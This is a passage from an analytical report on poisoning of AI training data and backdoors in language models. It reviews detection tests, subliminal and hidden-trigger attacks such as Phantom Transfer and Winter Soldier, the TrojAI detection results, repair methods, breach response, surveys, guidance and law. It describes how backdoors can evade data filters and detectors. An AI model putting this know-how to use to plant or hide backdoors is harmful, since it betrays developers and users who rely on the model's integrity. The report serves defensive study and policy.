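Suppose the trigger is a small coloured patch on a stop sign. The clean model might give "stop" a p-value of 0.80 and "speed limit" 0.02, while the suspect model gives them 0.01 and 0.90. The lower p-value is 0.01 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit", and the test takes the larger of these, 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, no label is plausible under both models, so the test flags the sign as poisoned. If the two datasets were independent and neither had a meaningful order, the test would flag at most $1-(1-0.05)^2$, or 9.75%, of items.

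The team tested this on 500 poisoned and 500 clean images that neither model had trained on. These are some of the results at the 0.05 threshold:

| Images | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success rate | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| Small photographs | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Small photographs | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
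| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The team poisoned random images in each pass through the data, so a model may have seen many more different poisoned images than the tiny percentages suggest. The pattern is still encouraging, since the test mostly misses attacks that don't work. It also did well against Witches' Brew, a subtler attack that slightly alters some pictures to make a model misclassify another chosen picture. That attack worked in 35 of 100 trials, and the test missed 9% of the poison with 3% false alarms.

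The guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only "effective" attacks, in which the poisoned model accepts the attacker's label alone and the clean model rejects it. The two models therefore disagree by definition, and the mathematics shows that this disagreement would be unusual between independent datasets. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker alters existing items, whereas a hostile provider normally adds new ones.

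The need for a clean version is an even bigger limitation. A developer who has a clean copy of the same dataset can find every altered file by comparing hashes, without training anything. The test would be more useful for comparing a new delivery with older, trusted data, but then legitimate differences between the two could also make the models disagree. The test also works only with a fixed list of labels. Preference selection might qualify because the worker chooses between two answers, but writing essays and scripts doesn't, because there is no fixed list to choose from.

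### Poison with nothing suspicious in it

All these checks rely on the assumption that a poisoned sample contains something to find, which work on subliminal learning has weakened. In the experiments summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with cats and then asked to continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes also developed a preference for cats, although the data never mentioned them. Researchers found the effect in several OpenAI models and in smaller open ones.

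As its title indicates, the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. If that is right, developers who train the whole model may face less risk from this version of the problem.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on this idea that worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which learned from it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample, and it could plant a behaviour triggered only by a password. The paper concludes that developers need to examine the finished model as well as the data.

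An attacker can also hide the target by leaving it out of the training text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) made language models learn secret responses to secret prompts when neither appeared anywhere in that text, so a search for repeated triggers would find nothing. The method was meant to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use it too. It required poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens. For a provider that supplies 0.1% of a corpus, that is up to 5% of its delivery, far more than Souly's attack needed but still well within a hostile provider's power.

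A provider that uses an AI model to write samples could in principle deliver this sort of poison unknowingly if someone had tampered with the model. Its reviewers could read every sample and approve them all in good faith.

### Measuring how much poison a pipeline tolerates

A developer deciding how many samples to inspect would like to know how small an attack it has to catch. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposed measuring this by poisoning one's own pipeline. The developer adds an artificial pattern covering 5% of each poisoned input and trains the model repeatedly with increasing shares of poisoned data. The resistance point is the share at which the backdoor reaches about half of its full strength. A real attack should need at least as much poison, because a model learns the artificial pattern more easily than any realistic trigger.

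For one model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then searched for training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random noise in the labels, that raised the resistance point without lowering accuracy much.

| Task | Resistance point before | After | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
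| Pictures of clothing | 0.035% | 0.120% | 2.2 points |
| Smiling or not | 0.031% | 0.121% | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% | 0.032% | 2.8 points |
| ImageNet (1.3 million photographs) | 0.004% | 0.010% | 3.3 points |
| Whether one text implies another | 0.402% | 1.566% | 1.3 points |

For CIFAR-10, the new settings raised the number of images from three to 16. This makes a spot check noticeably easier. With three bad images, an inspector would have to look at about 31,600 of the 50,000 for a 95% chance of finding one, but with 16 about 8,500 would do. (These figures allow for the inspector never drawing the same image twice, which matters in a small dataset.)

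Raising the CIFAR-10 resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42. The more resistant settings also made a model worse at recognising a class with few examples, probably because the training program has trouble distinguishing rare legitimate examples from poisoned ones.

The method predates the evidence that attacks on language models need a roughly constant number of samples, and it's hard to apply to a large model today. Each audit trained 27 models and the main search trained 360, and nobody could afford to train that many frontier models. A fivefold increase in the number of samples an attacker needs would also do little to stop someone who controls a provider's account. If Souly's attacker needed 1,250 documents instead of 250, those documents would still make up less than 1% of the 155,000-document delivery. The method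 makes more sense for small classifiers that a company retrains often, like the one Mitiga describes.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Ordinary testing exposes a backdoor only if the tester guesses the trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the suggestion if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The paper looks for the trigger phrase in the weights that fine-tuning changed.

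The largest programme of tests on this problem was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. Teams submitted detection programs, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often can't see the data behind a model they obtain from someone else. Finding poisoned samples in a dataset was outside its scope.

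Some teams analysed a model's weights, meaning its internal numbers, for unusual statistics. This is fast, but it works best when the analyst has many similar models with and without backdoors for comparison, and it became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion did better. It searches for an input that reliably produces one suspicious output, in effect working backwards to the trigger. These are the best scores that trigger inversion and related methods achieved:

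| Type of model | Date of test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text classifiers and other small language tools | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Android app classifiers | 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

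The test was probably fairly easy, which would explain the perfect score on large language models even though the same report calls such models a "security crisis" and says they have made traditional detection methods obsolete. The test's backdoors had fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as responses, and they worked more than 95% of the time. The winning detector, BAIT, relied on the fixed responses. A model trained to produce one sentence will assign a very high probability to each word of it once given the first, so BAIT tried every possible first word and looked for a chain of unusually high probabilities. A backdoor that made a model insert a different flaw into each program it wrote would leave no such chain.

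The programme's evaluators then tested the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 more models, whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly chance, though the exact scores mean little with so few models. Weaker backdoors don't always reduce detection this much. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, they had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Later training can weaken a backdoor without removing it, so a developer's own safety training could leave one that still works occasionally and is harder to detect.

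False alarms are also a problem. Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues found that these "natural" trojans misled their detectors. An attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents, or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

*ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned language models for a harder test, in which the auditor has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Some of its backdoored models scored very differently from normal on truthfulness tests or became easier to persuade to give harmful answers in general. An unexplained change like this after a provider's data is added would be worth investigating, though many training changes unrelated to poisoning could also cause it.

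### After a provider reports a breach

Unlike a routine audit, a breach report gives investigators a reason to suspect particular samples. Suppose the provider of database scripts announces on April 20 that an intruder stole its upload key on March 24, and that the key stopped working on April 9. The developer first has to determine the exposure window, the period when the intruder could have made changes.

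The provider's dates are only a starting point. Fireworks revised its account of what its intruders had reached, and at least one credential for Uber's data seems to have worked for a day after Fireworks found the misuse. The window should therefore end when the last stolen credential stopped working, even if the provider found the intruder earlier. If nobody kept logs, the cautious choice is to start the window on the day the provider received the key. For the link that Microsoft's researchers posted, the window would last almost three years.

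Which samples are suspect depends on what the key permitted. If it could only add files, the suspect samples are those that arrived during the window. If it could overwrite files, older samples are suspect too, and the developer has to compare their hashes with those from a snapshot taken before March 24. If the intruder could edit the contractors' instructions, the developer should also suspect honest workers' answers until someone has checked that the instructions are back to normal.

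Suppose the key could only add files, and the developer's records list 40,000 samples from the provider during the window. The developer traces them forward and finds that 31,000 passed the cleaning filters. A snapshot from April 1 contains 12,000 of these, and one from April 15 contains all 31,000. Model A trained on the earlier snapshot. Model B began as a copy of Model A and then trained on other data, while Model C trained on Model A's answers. Models B and C did not train on any suspect samples directly, but both belong on the list of possibly affected models, and the results on subliminal learning are a good reason to include Model C. Without lineage records, the developer would have to reconstruct all this from engineers' memories and old configuration files.

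The developer then puts the 40,000 samples in quarantine, where no training program can read them. Deleting them would destroy the evidence, as Notion's case suggested. A group this small is also practical to inspect. If it contains 250 poisoned samples, about 480 inspections give a 95% chance of finding one. If the same 250 were in a repository of a billion samples, that would take about 12 million inspections. The provider can help by asking its experts to confirm that the stored answers are the ones they wrote.

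If this turns up nothing, the developer still has to decide what to do about the models. The safest response is to retrain them without the suspect samples. That may be practical if the samples were used only in fine-tuning, because the developer can start again from the model as it was before that stage. For pretraining, the developer may be able to resume from a checkpoint saved before the first suspect sample was read, but only if it recorded the order in which the program read the data. Otherwise it may have to repeat the whole run, and many developers would be reluctant to do that on suspicion alone.

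#### From a bad answer back to the samples

Sometimes an investigation starts with a model that does something alarming. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested methods that score each training sample by how much it seems to have contributed to a given answer. The researchers poisoned 250 (5%) of 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. Each poisoned instruction began with "TY", and its answer had the opposite sentiment. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, their method identified the poisoned samples with nearly 100% precision. Older methods based on gradients, the adjustments each sample makes to the model, did badly because the clean and poisoned samples were so similar.

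This is a good result, but the test was easier than the problem a developer would face. One sample in 20 was poisoned, compared with one in 620 in the provider example. Once an investigator knows that "TY" is the trigger, an ordinary text search will also list every sample containing it. The method would be more valuable when the investigator has a bad answer but can't tell which part of the prompt caused it. In either case, someone has to trigger the backdoor first, and the attacker may be the only person who knows how.

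#### Repairing a model

A developer that can't retrain without the suspect data, perhaps because it can't tell which samples are suspect, can try to make the backdoor harmless. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this by planting a second, benign backdoor. The method copies 20% to 30% of the training samples, adds its own trigger to the copies and gives them new labels. In a task with the labels "negative" (0) and "positive" (1), for example, the copies get labels 2 and 3, which mean the same things. After fine-tuning, the developer adds the benign trigger to every input and accepts only the new labels. The attacker's trigger was tied to an old label, so it loses most of its influence. For tasks such as mathematics, where the model writes out an answer, the copies get a special prefix instead of a new label.

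The team tested five or six kinds of attack on each task:

| Task | Model | Attack success rate without P2P | With P2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Llama 3.1 | 99.8–100% | 4.1–10.7% |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | Llama 3.1 | 98.3–100% | 6.5–19.7% |
| Topic of news stories | Llama 3.1 | 94.1–99.1% | 0–1.9% |
| Mathematics problems | Qwen 3 | 90.7–94.3% | 0–0.8% |

Accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same. Some of the attacks that still appeared to succeed were probably ordinary errors, since a model that gets 96% of film reviews right will mislabel about 4% even without an attack, but that can't explain a success rate of nearly 20%.

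P2P works during fine-tuning on suspect data, so it can't clean a finished model without another round of training. Every later input must also include the benign trigger. A company that runs its own model can add the trigger automatically, but it can't ensure that people who download the model will do the same. All the tested attacks aimed at one fixed label or answer. An agent that leaks data while doing its job properly would be a much harder test.

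Repair seems to work best when the defender knows what to remove. In one set of TrojAI experiments on small language models, a team recovered the triggers and used them to train the backdoors out of the models, cutting the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Souly's team needed only a few examples to suppress a backdoor when they knew its behaviour. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. After a breach at a provider, the developer often won't know whether there was a backdoor.

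### What questionnaires and certificates leave untested

Developers commonly send a new provider a security questionnaire and ask for a certificate from an outside auditor. These can reveal that a provider has no multi-factor login or never cancels old accounts, and fixing such faults makes a break-in less likely. But in a questionnaire, the provider describes its own practices. A certificate under a standard such as ISO 27001 shows that an auditor examined how the company manages security risks, usually by reviewing policies and a selection of records.

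Neither involves reading training samples. A provider could pass both while a contractor with a valid account submits a poisoned script once a week, or while the provider's sample-writing model passes on a hidden trait. Passing both also doesn't show how many imitation poisoned samples the provider's reviewers would catch, or whether the provider's key to the developer's bucket can be used to overwrite files.

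With the provider's agreement, the developer can test these things directly. It can plant harmless imitations of malicious samples and count how many the reviewers flag, and try to overwrite a dummy file with the provider's key. It can also hold a recall drill by choosing a past week at random and asking for a list of every sample the provider delivered that week, the snapshots that contain those samples and the models trained on those snapshots. If the list takes a month to produce, the developer will find that out before a real breach.

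## Surveys, official guidance and law

Few organisations seem to run these checks, or even simpler ones. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 30% reported robust validation of training data and 23% reported adversarial testing. It isn't clear which organisations those percentages describe. The chart's caption limits them to breaches involving an AI model, which would be about 78 organisations, but the text beside it refers to breached organisations in general (600).

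### What organisations report

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the IBM study each year. For the 2025 edition, it held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached in the following twelve months. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) and *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) give some of the newer results, and *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, adds others.

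| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Reported a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Most common causes or types | Supply chain compromise, including apps, APIs and plug-ins (30%) | Compromised APIs, apps or plug-ins (27%); cloud misconfigurations (27%) |

The causes match the two routes into a repository fairly well, since a compromised plug-in resembles a compromised provider and a cloud misconfiguration can leave an entry point open. But the figures cover every kind of attack on AI systems, including theft. In 2025, 15% of the organisations with an AI incident, about 12 of the 600, reported data poisoning. Another 29% (about 23) reported a loss of data integrity, which suggests that data was changed, though not necessarily training data.

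The 2026 results, unlike those from 2025, allow a rough comparison of breach rates with and without access controls. Only 40% of organisations said they used access controls on AI models and data. If that figure covers all 602 organisations, about 4% of those with controls had an AI-related breach, against 32% of those without. The real difference is probably smaller. The two questions were worded differently, and an organisation that has just suffered a breach is likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper".

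Organisations give too little attention to keys that belong to programs, given how often stolen ones appear in the case reports. According to Baker Donelson, 46% of organisations secured such machine identities in their AI work. Of those, 36% monitored how the identities behaved, or about one in six organisations overall.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals about attacks on machine learning for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. People with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence because it comes from six separate tests on the answers of 12 people. The paper's results on privacy are also inconsistent, since the table links concern to work experience and the text links it to education.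 The team recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which drew on interviews with fifteen people in industry, found that companies can't assure clients that an AI system is secure because they can't be sure of their vendors' security. A developer whose sample provider rents a labelling tool has this problem with both the provider and the tool's vendor.

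Earlier studies also found a lack of preparation. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that most of the engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). Both studies predate much of today's trade in training data for language models, so they offer little evidence about current practice.

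### One survey found 2%, another 26%

IO, which sells a security and privacy compliance platform, surveyed 3,001 security managers in the UK and US in 2025. It reported that 26% of their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year. IBM's figure for the same year works out at 2% of organisations, all of which had suffered some kind of breach.

Part of the gap comes from IBM's definition of a data breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk. The 2025 edition of its study also included only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records. An attacker who added 250 poisoned documents and exposed no records would not have caused a breach by IBM's definition, so the study mostly captures poisoning that happened alongside a theft.

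IO's figure is probably too high. Many organisations use AI without training it, and a manager at one of them might count a chatbot's wrong answers, or a malicious instruction hidden in a document, as poisoning. To confirm even one of the roughly 780 reported cases, an investigator would need the altered samples and evidence that a model trained on them. It is unlikely that a quarter of the surveyed organisations had that evidence, given how little of it is public. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, generalises the survey answers to firms as a whole.

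Organisations can also report only the breaches they know about. In IBM's 2025 sample, security teams found half of the breaches, outside parties found 31%, and the attackers disclosed 19%. A poisoner would have no reason to disclose an attack. Breaches through a vendor or supply chain took an average of 196 days to identify and another 71 to contain, long enough for a developer to take many snapshots and train several models.

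Both companies sell products that address the problems they measure, which may affect which questions they ask and which answers they put in a press release. IBM is unusually open about its study's limits. In the 2025 edition, it warns that the sample isn't scientific, that margins of error can't be applied, and that nobody tested whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. It also says the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

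Each edition covers different organisations, so the rise from 13% to 21% may partly reflect who took part. Baker Donelson also reports that 68% of organisations with an AI incident lacked AI governance policies, up from 63%. These two figures may not be comparable, because the 63% in the 2025 edition referred to all organisations and included 22% that were still writing their policies.

### What official bodies advise

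Four documents contain most of the official and semi-official advice on poisoned data, all of it voluntary. The NSA guidance of May 2025, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others co-signed, gives the most detail on storing and checking data. NIST's 2025 taxonomy mainly classifies attacks and describes known defences. *ATLAS*, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a regularly updated catalogue of attackers' techniques, each linked to possible countermeasures. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the volunteer security organisation OWASP, is part of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

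| Document | Advice for a buyer of data | Advice for the operator of an entry point |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Inspect data before import, check hashes and signatures, and consider requiring a formal certificate from the provider | Restrict access, sign data on arrival, and treat user feedback as strictly as training data |
| NIST | Check downloads against the publisher's hashes and filter out suspicious samples | Little that is specific to uploads |
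| MITRE | Keep provenance records and clean the data | Control access to stored models and data |
| OWASP | Vet data vendors, and record where data came from and how it changed | Isolate models from unverified sources and keep versions of datasets |

The NSA advises developers to verify and validate a system every time new data or user feedback goes in. This matters for companies that collect material from their own products. A tool that stores users' files automatically, as Grok Build did, would need that check before any of those files entered a training set.

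*ATLAS* also collects incidents, including one involving Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Kakkad and colleagues describe how Tay learned from conversations in real time and was posting harmful messages within 24 hours, after users had sent it similar ones. Tay was designed to learn from strangers, so users did not have to break in. Some of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated users' words on request, so it is hard to say how much it had learned.

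OWASP has since published a separate list for AI agents, dated 2026, with an entry on poisoned memory and context. The entry covers what an agent reads or stores while it works. Such poisoning becomes a training problem if a developer later trains on a recording of that work, as in the experiments in *Malice in Agentland*.

It's hard to tell how many developers follow any of this advice. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) lists recording the sources of training data and keeping hashes of it among the new ideas discussed at an industry meeting in September 2025. The NSA had recommended both four months earlier. The participants were specialists in software supply chains, so they already used similar records for code.

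### Where the advice and the tests disagree

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems reported by developers, observes that the high-level frameworks for AI security are based on theoretical models in the literature. That may explain why some of the NSA's advice fits poorly with the results of experiments on backdoors.

The NSA's guidance suggests adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned samples. This should help against an attack on a model's general quality, where Halder and colleagues found that the damage depends on the share of data that is poisoned. It does little against a backdoor, as experiments by Souly and colleagues showed later in 2025, so a developer could spend a great deal on extra data and gain almost no protection against one.

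The NSA also advises operators to distinguish poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in the inputs a system receives. It says that slow changes in performance suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. A backdoor or other narrow attack may cause no visible change in performance, as with Dahme's vehicle model, whose overall accuracy did not reveal the poisoning.

The NSA's advice on anomaly detection would help against crude poison, but most of the filters in *Malice in Agentland* missed nearly all the poisoned recordings. The NSA acknowledges part of the difficulty, calling filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and saying it is impractical for now to prescribe precise methods. It sensibly asks providers for test results showing that their filters work, but doesn't specify which attacks the tests should include. AprielGuard, one of the filters for agents' recordings, did well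 in only one of its four tests, so a provider could report only the test in which its filter did well.

The NSA recommends certificates in which a data provider attests that its systems are free from *known* compromised data, but no experiment has tested them. Mercor could honestly have signed one in the days between the attack on LiteLLM and the discovery of the breach. A certificate might still help if it required the provider to search its records before signing, or made the provider liable for a false statement.

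The four documents omit some useful controls and mention others without the detail needed to make them work. The NSA bases access control on how sensitive the data is, which is a good way to decide who may read it but not who may change it. A copy of a public dataset isn't sensitive, yet overwriting it could poison every model trained on it. None of the documents describes a key that lets a provider add files but not replace them, although Amazon's storage service can enforce this.

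The NSA recommends combining several models so that poisoned data affects only some of them. It doesn't say that all of a provider's samples must go to the same model, which is the most important condition when a whole provider is corrupt.

Its instruction that suspicious data "should not be stored" could also hamper an investigation. Quarantine would give the same protection and preserve the evidence.

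### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act is the law that deals most directly with poisoned training data. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system. This report calls that company the developer and uses "data provider" for the firm that supplies its samples.

Articles 10 and 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 10, the developer must manage its training data properly, which includes considering where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and whether it contains biases or gaps. The data must also be relevant, representative enough for its purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors.

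Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names data poisoning. Where appropriate, the developer must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. The article doesn't prescribe a method or specify how small an attack the developer has to catch.

Suppose a bank trains a credit-scoring model on files that an outside firm has labelled. Article 10 would require the bank to manage the labelling process and look for errors. If an intruder at the firm changed a few hundred labels, Article 15 would also be relevant. The bank wouldn't necessarily have broken the law by missing the changes, since a regulator would also have to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

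Neither article applies yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

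The regulation changes Article 10 only slightly, mainly by moving a rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The change for Article 15 could matter more. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in that law. Those conditions include showing the level of protection Article 15 requires, so a manufacturer shouldn't be able to use this route to avoid addressing poisoning.

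Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help the developer needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't list datasets, but a labelling firm probably counts as supplying a service. The 2026 regulation makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers that publish their tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this exemption may cover the compilers of many public datasets.

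Most of the large language models in the experiments and incidents described so far would not be high-risk systems in themselves. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They require developers to publish a summary of their training content, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content*. Developers of the most capable models must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. This duty doesn't mention training data, so it is less explicit about poisoning than Article 15.

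The 2026 regulation also strengthens the EU's AI Office. For the systems it supervises directly, the office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data. After a suspected poisoning, such an order could preserve the developer's snapshots and training logs.

### Whether a developer must report a poisoned delivery

In the United States, state AI transparency laws would rarely require a developer to report a poisoned delivery. Suppose a developer finds that an intruder added 250 malicious database scripts to a provider's delivery, and that one of the developer's models has been trained on them. Nobody has triggered the backdoor, and the intruder took no personal data.

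California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lawyer could also argue that the modification wasn't unauthorised, because the developer made it by training on data it didn't know was bad. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An unused backdoor in database scripts seems to fit none of these categories.

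New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The deadline applies only to reportable events.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners and whether they bought or licensed it. The summary could help an outsider work out which developers had used a compromised dataset, but it doesn't have to mention security incidents and is too general to identify a delivery from a particular week.

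The older state laws on data breaches apply only when outsiders obtain personal information. If the intruder had also copied the contractors' identity documents, the provider would probably have to notify those contractors. Those notices could be accurate without mentioning the altered scripts.

A US federal rule requires companies listed on the country's stock exchanges to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule's definition of an incident includes events that jeopardise the integrity of information, so tampering can count even if nobody steals anything. But the company itself first decides whether an incident is material, and it may not consider 250 bad samples in one delivery important enough until someone shows what the model learned from them.

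In most cases, the developer's right to hear about an intrusion depends on its contract with the provider. The contract can set a deadline for notice, cover altered as well as stolen data, and require the provider to preserve its logs and original files. Without such terms, a provider that finds no theft of personal data may have no clear legal duty to tell the developer that an intruder could have changed the samples.
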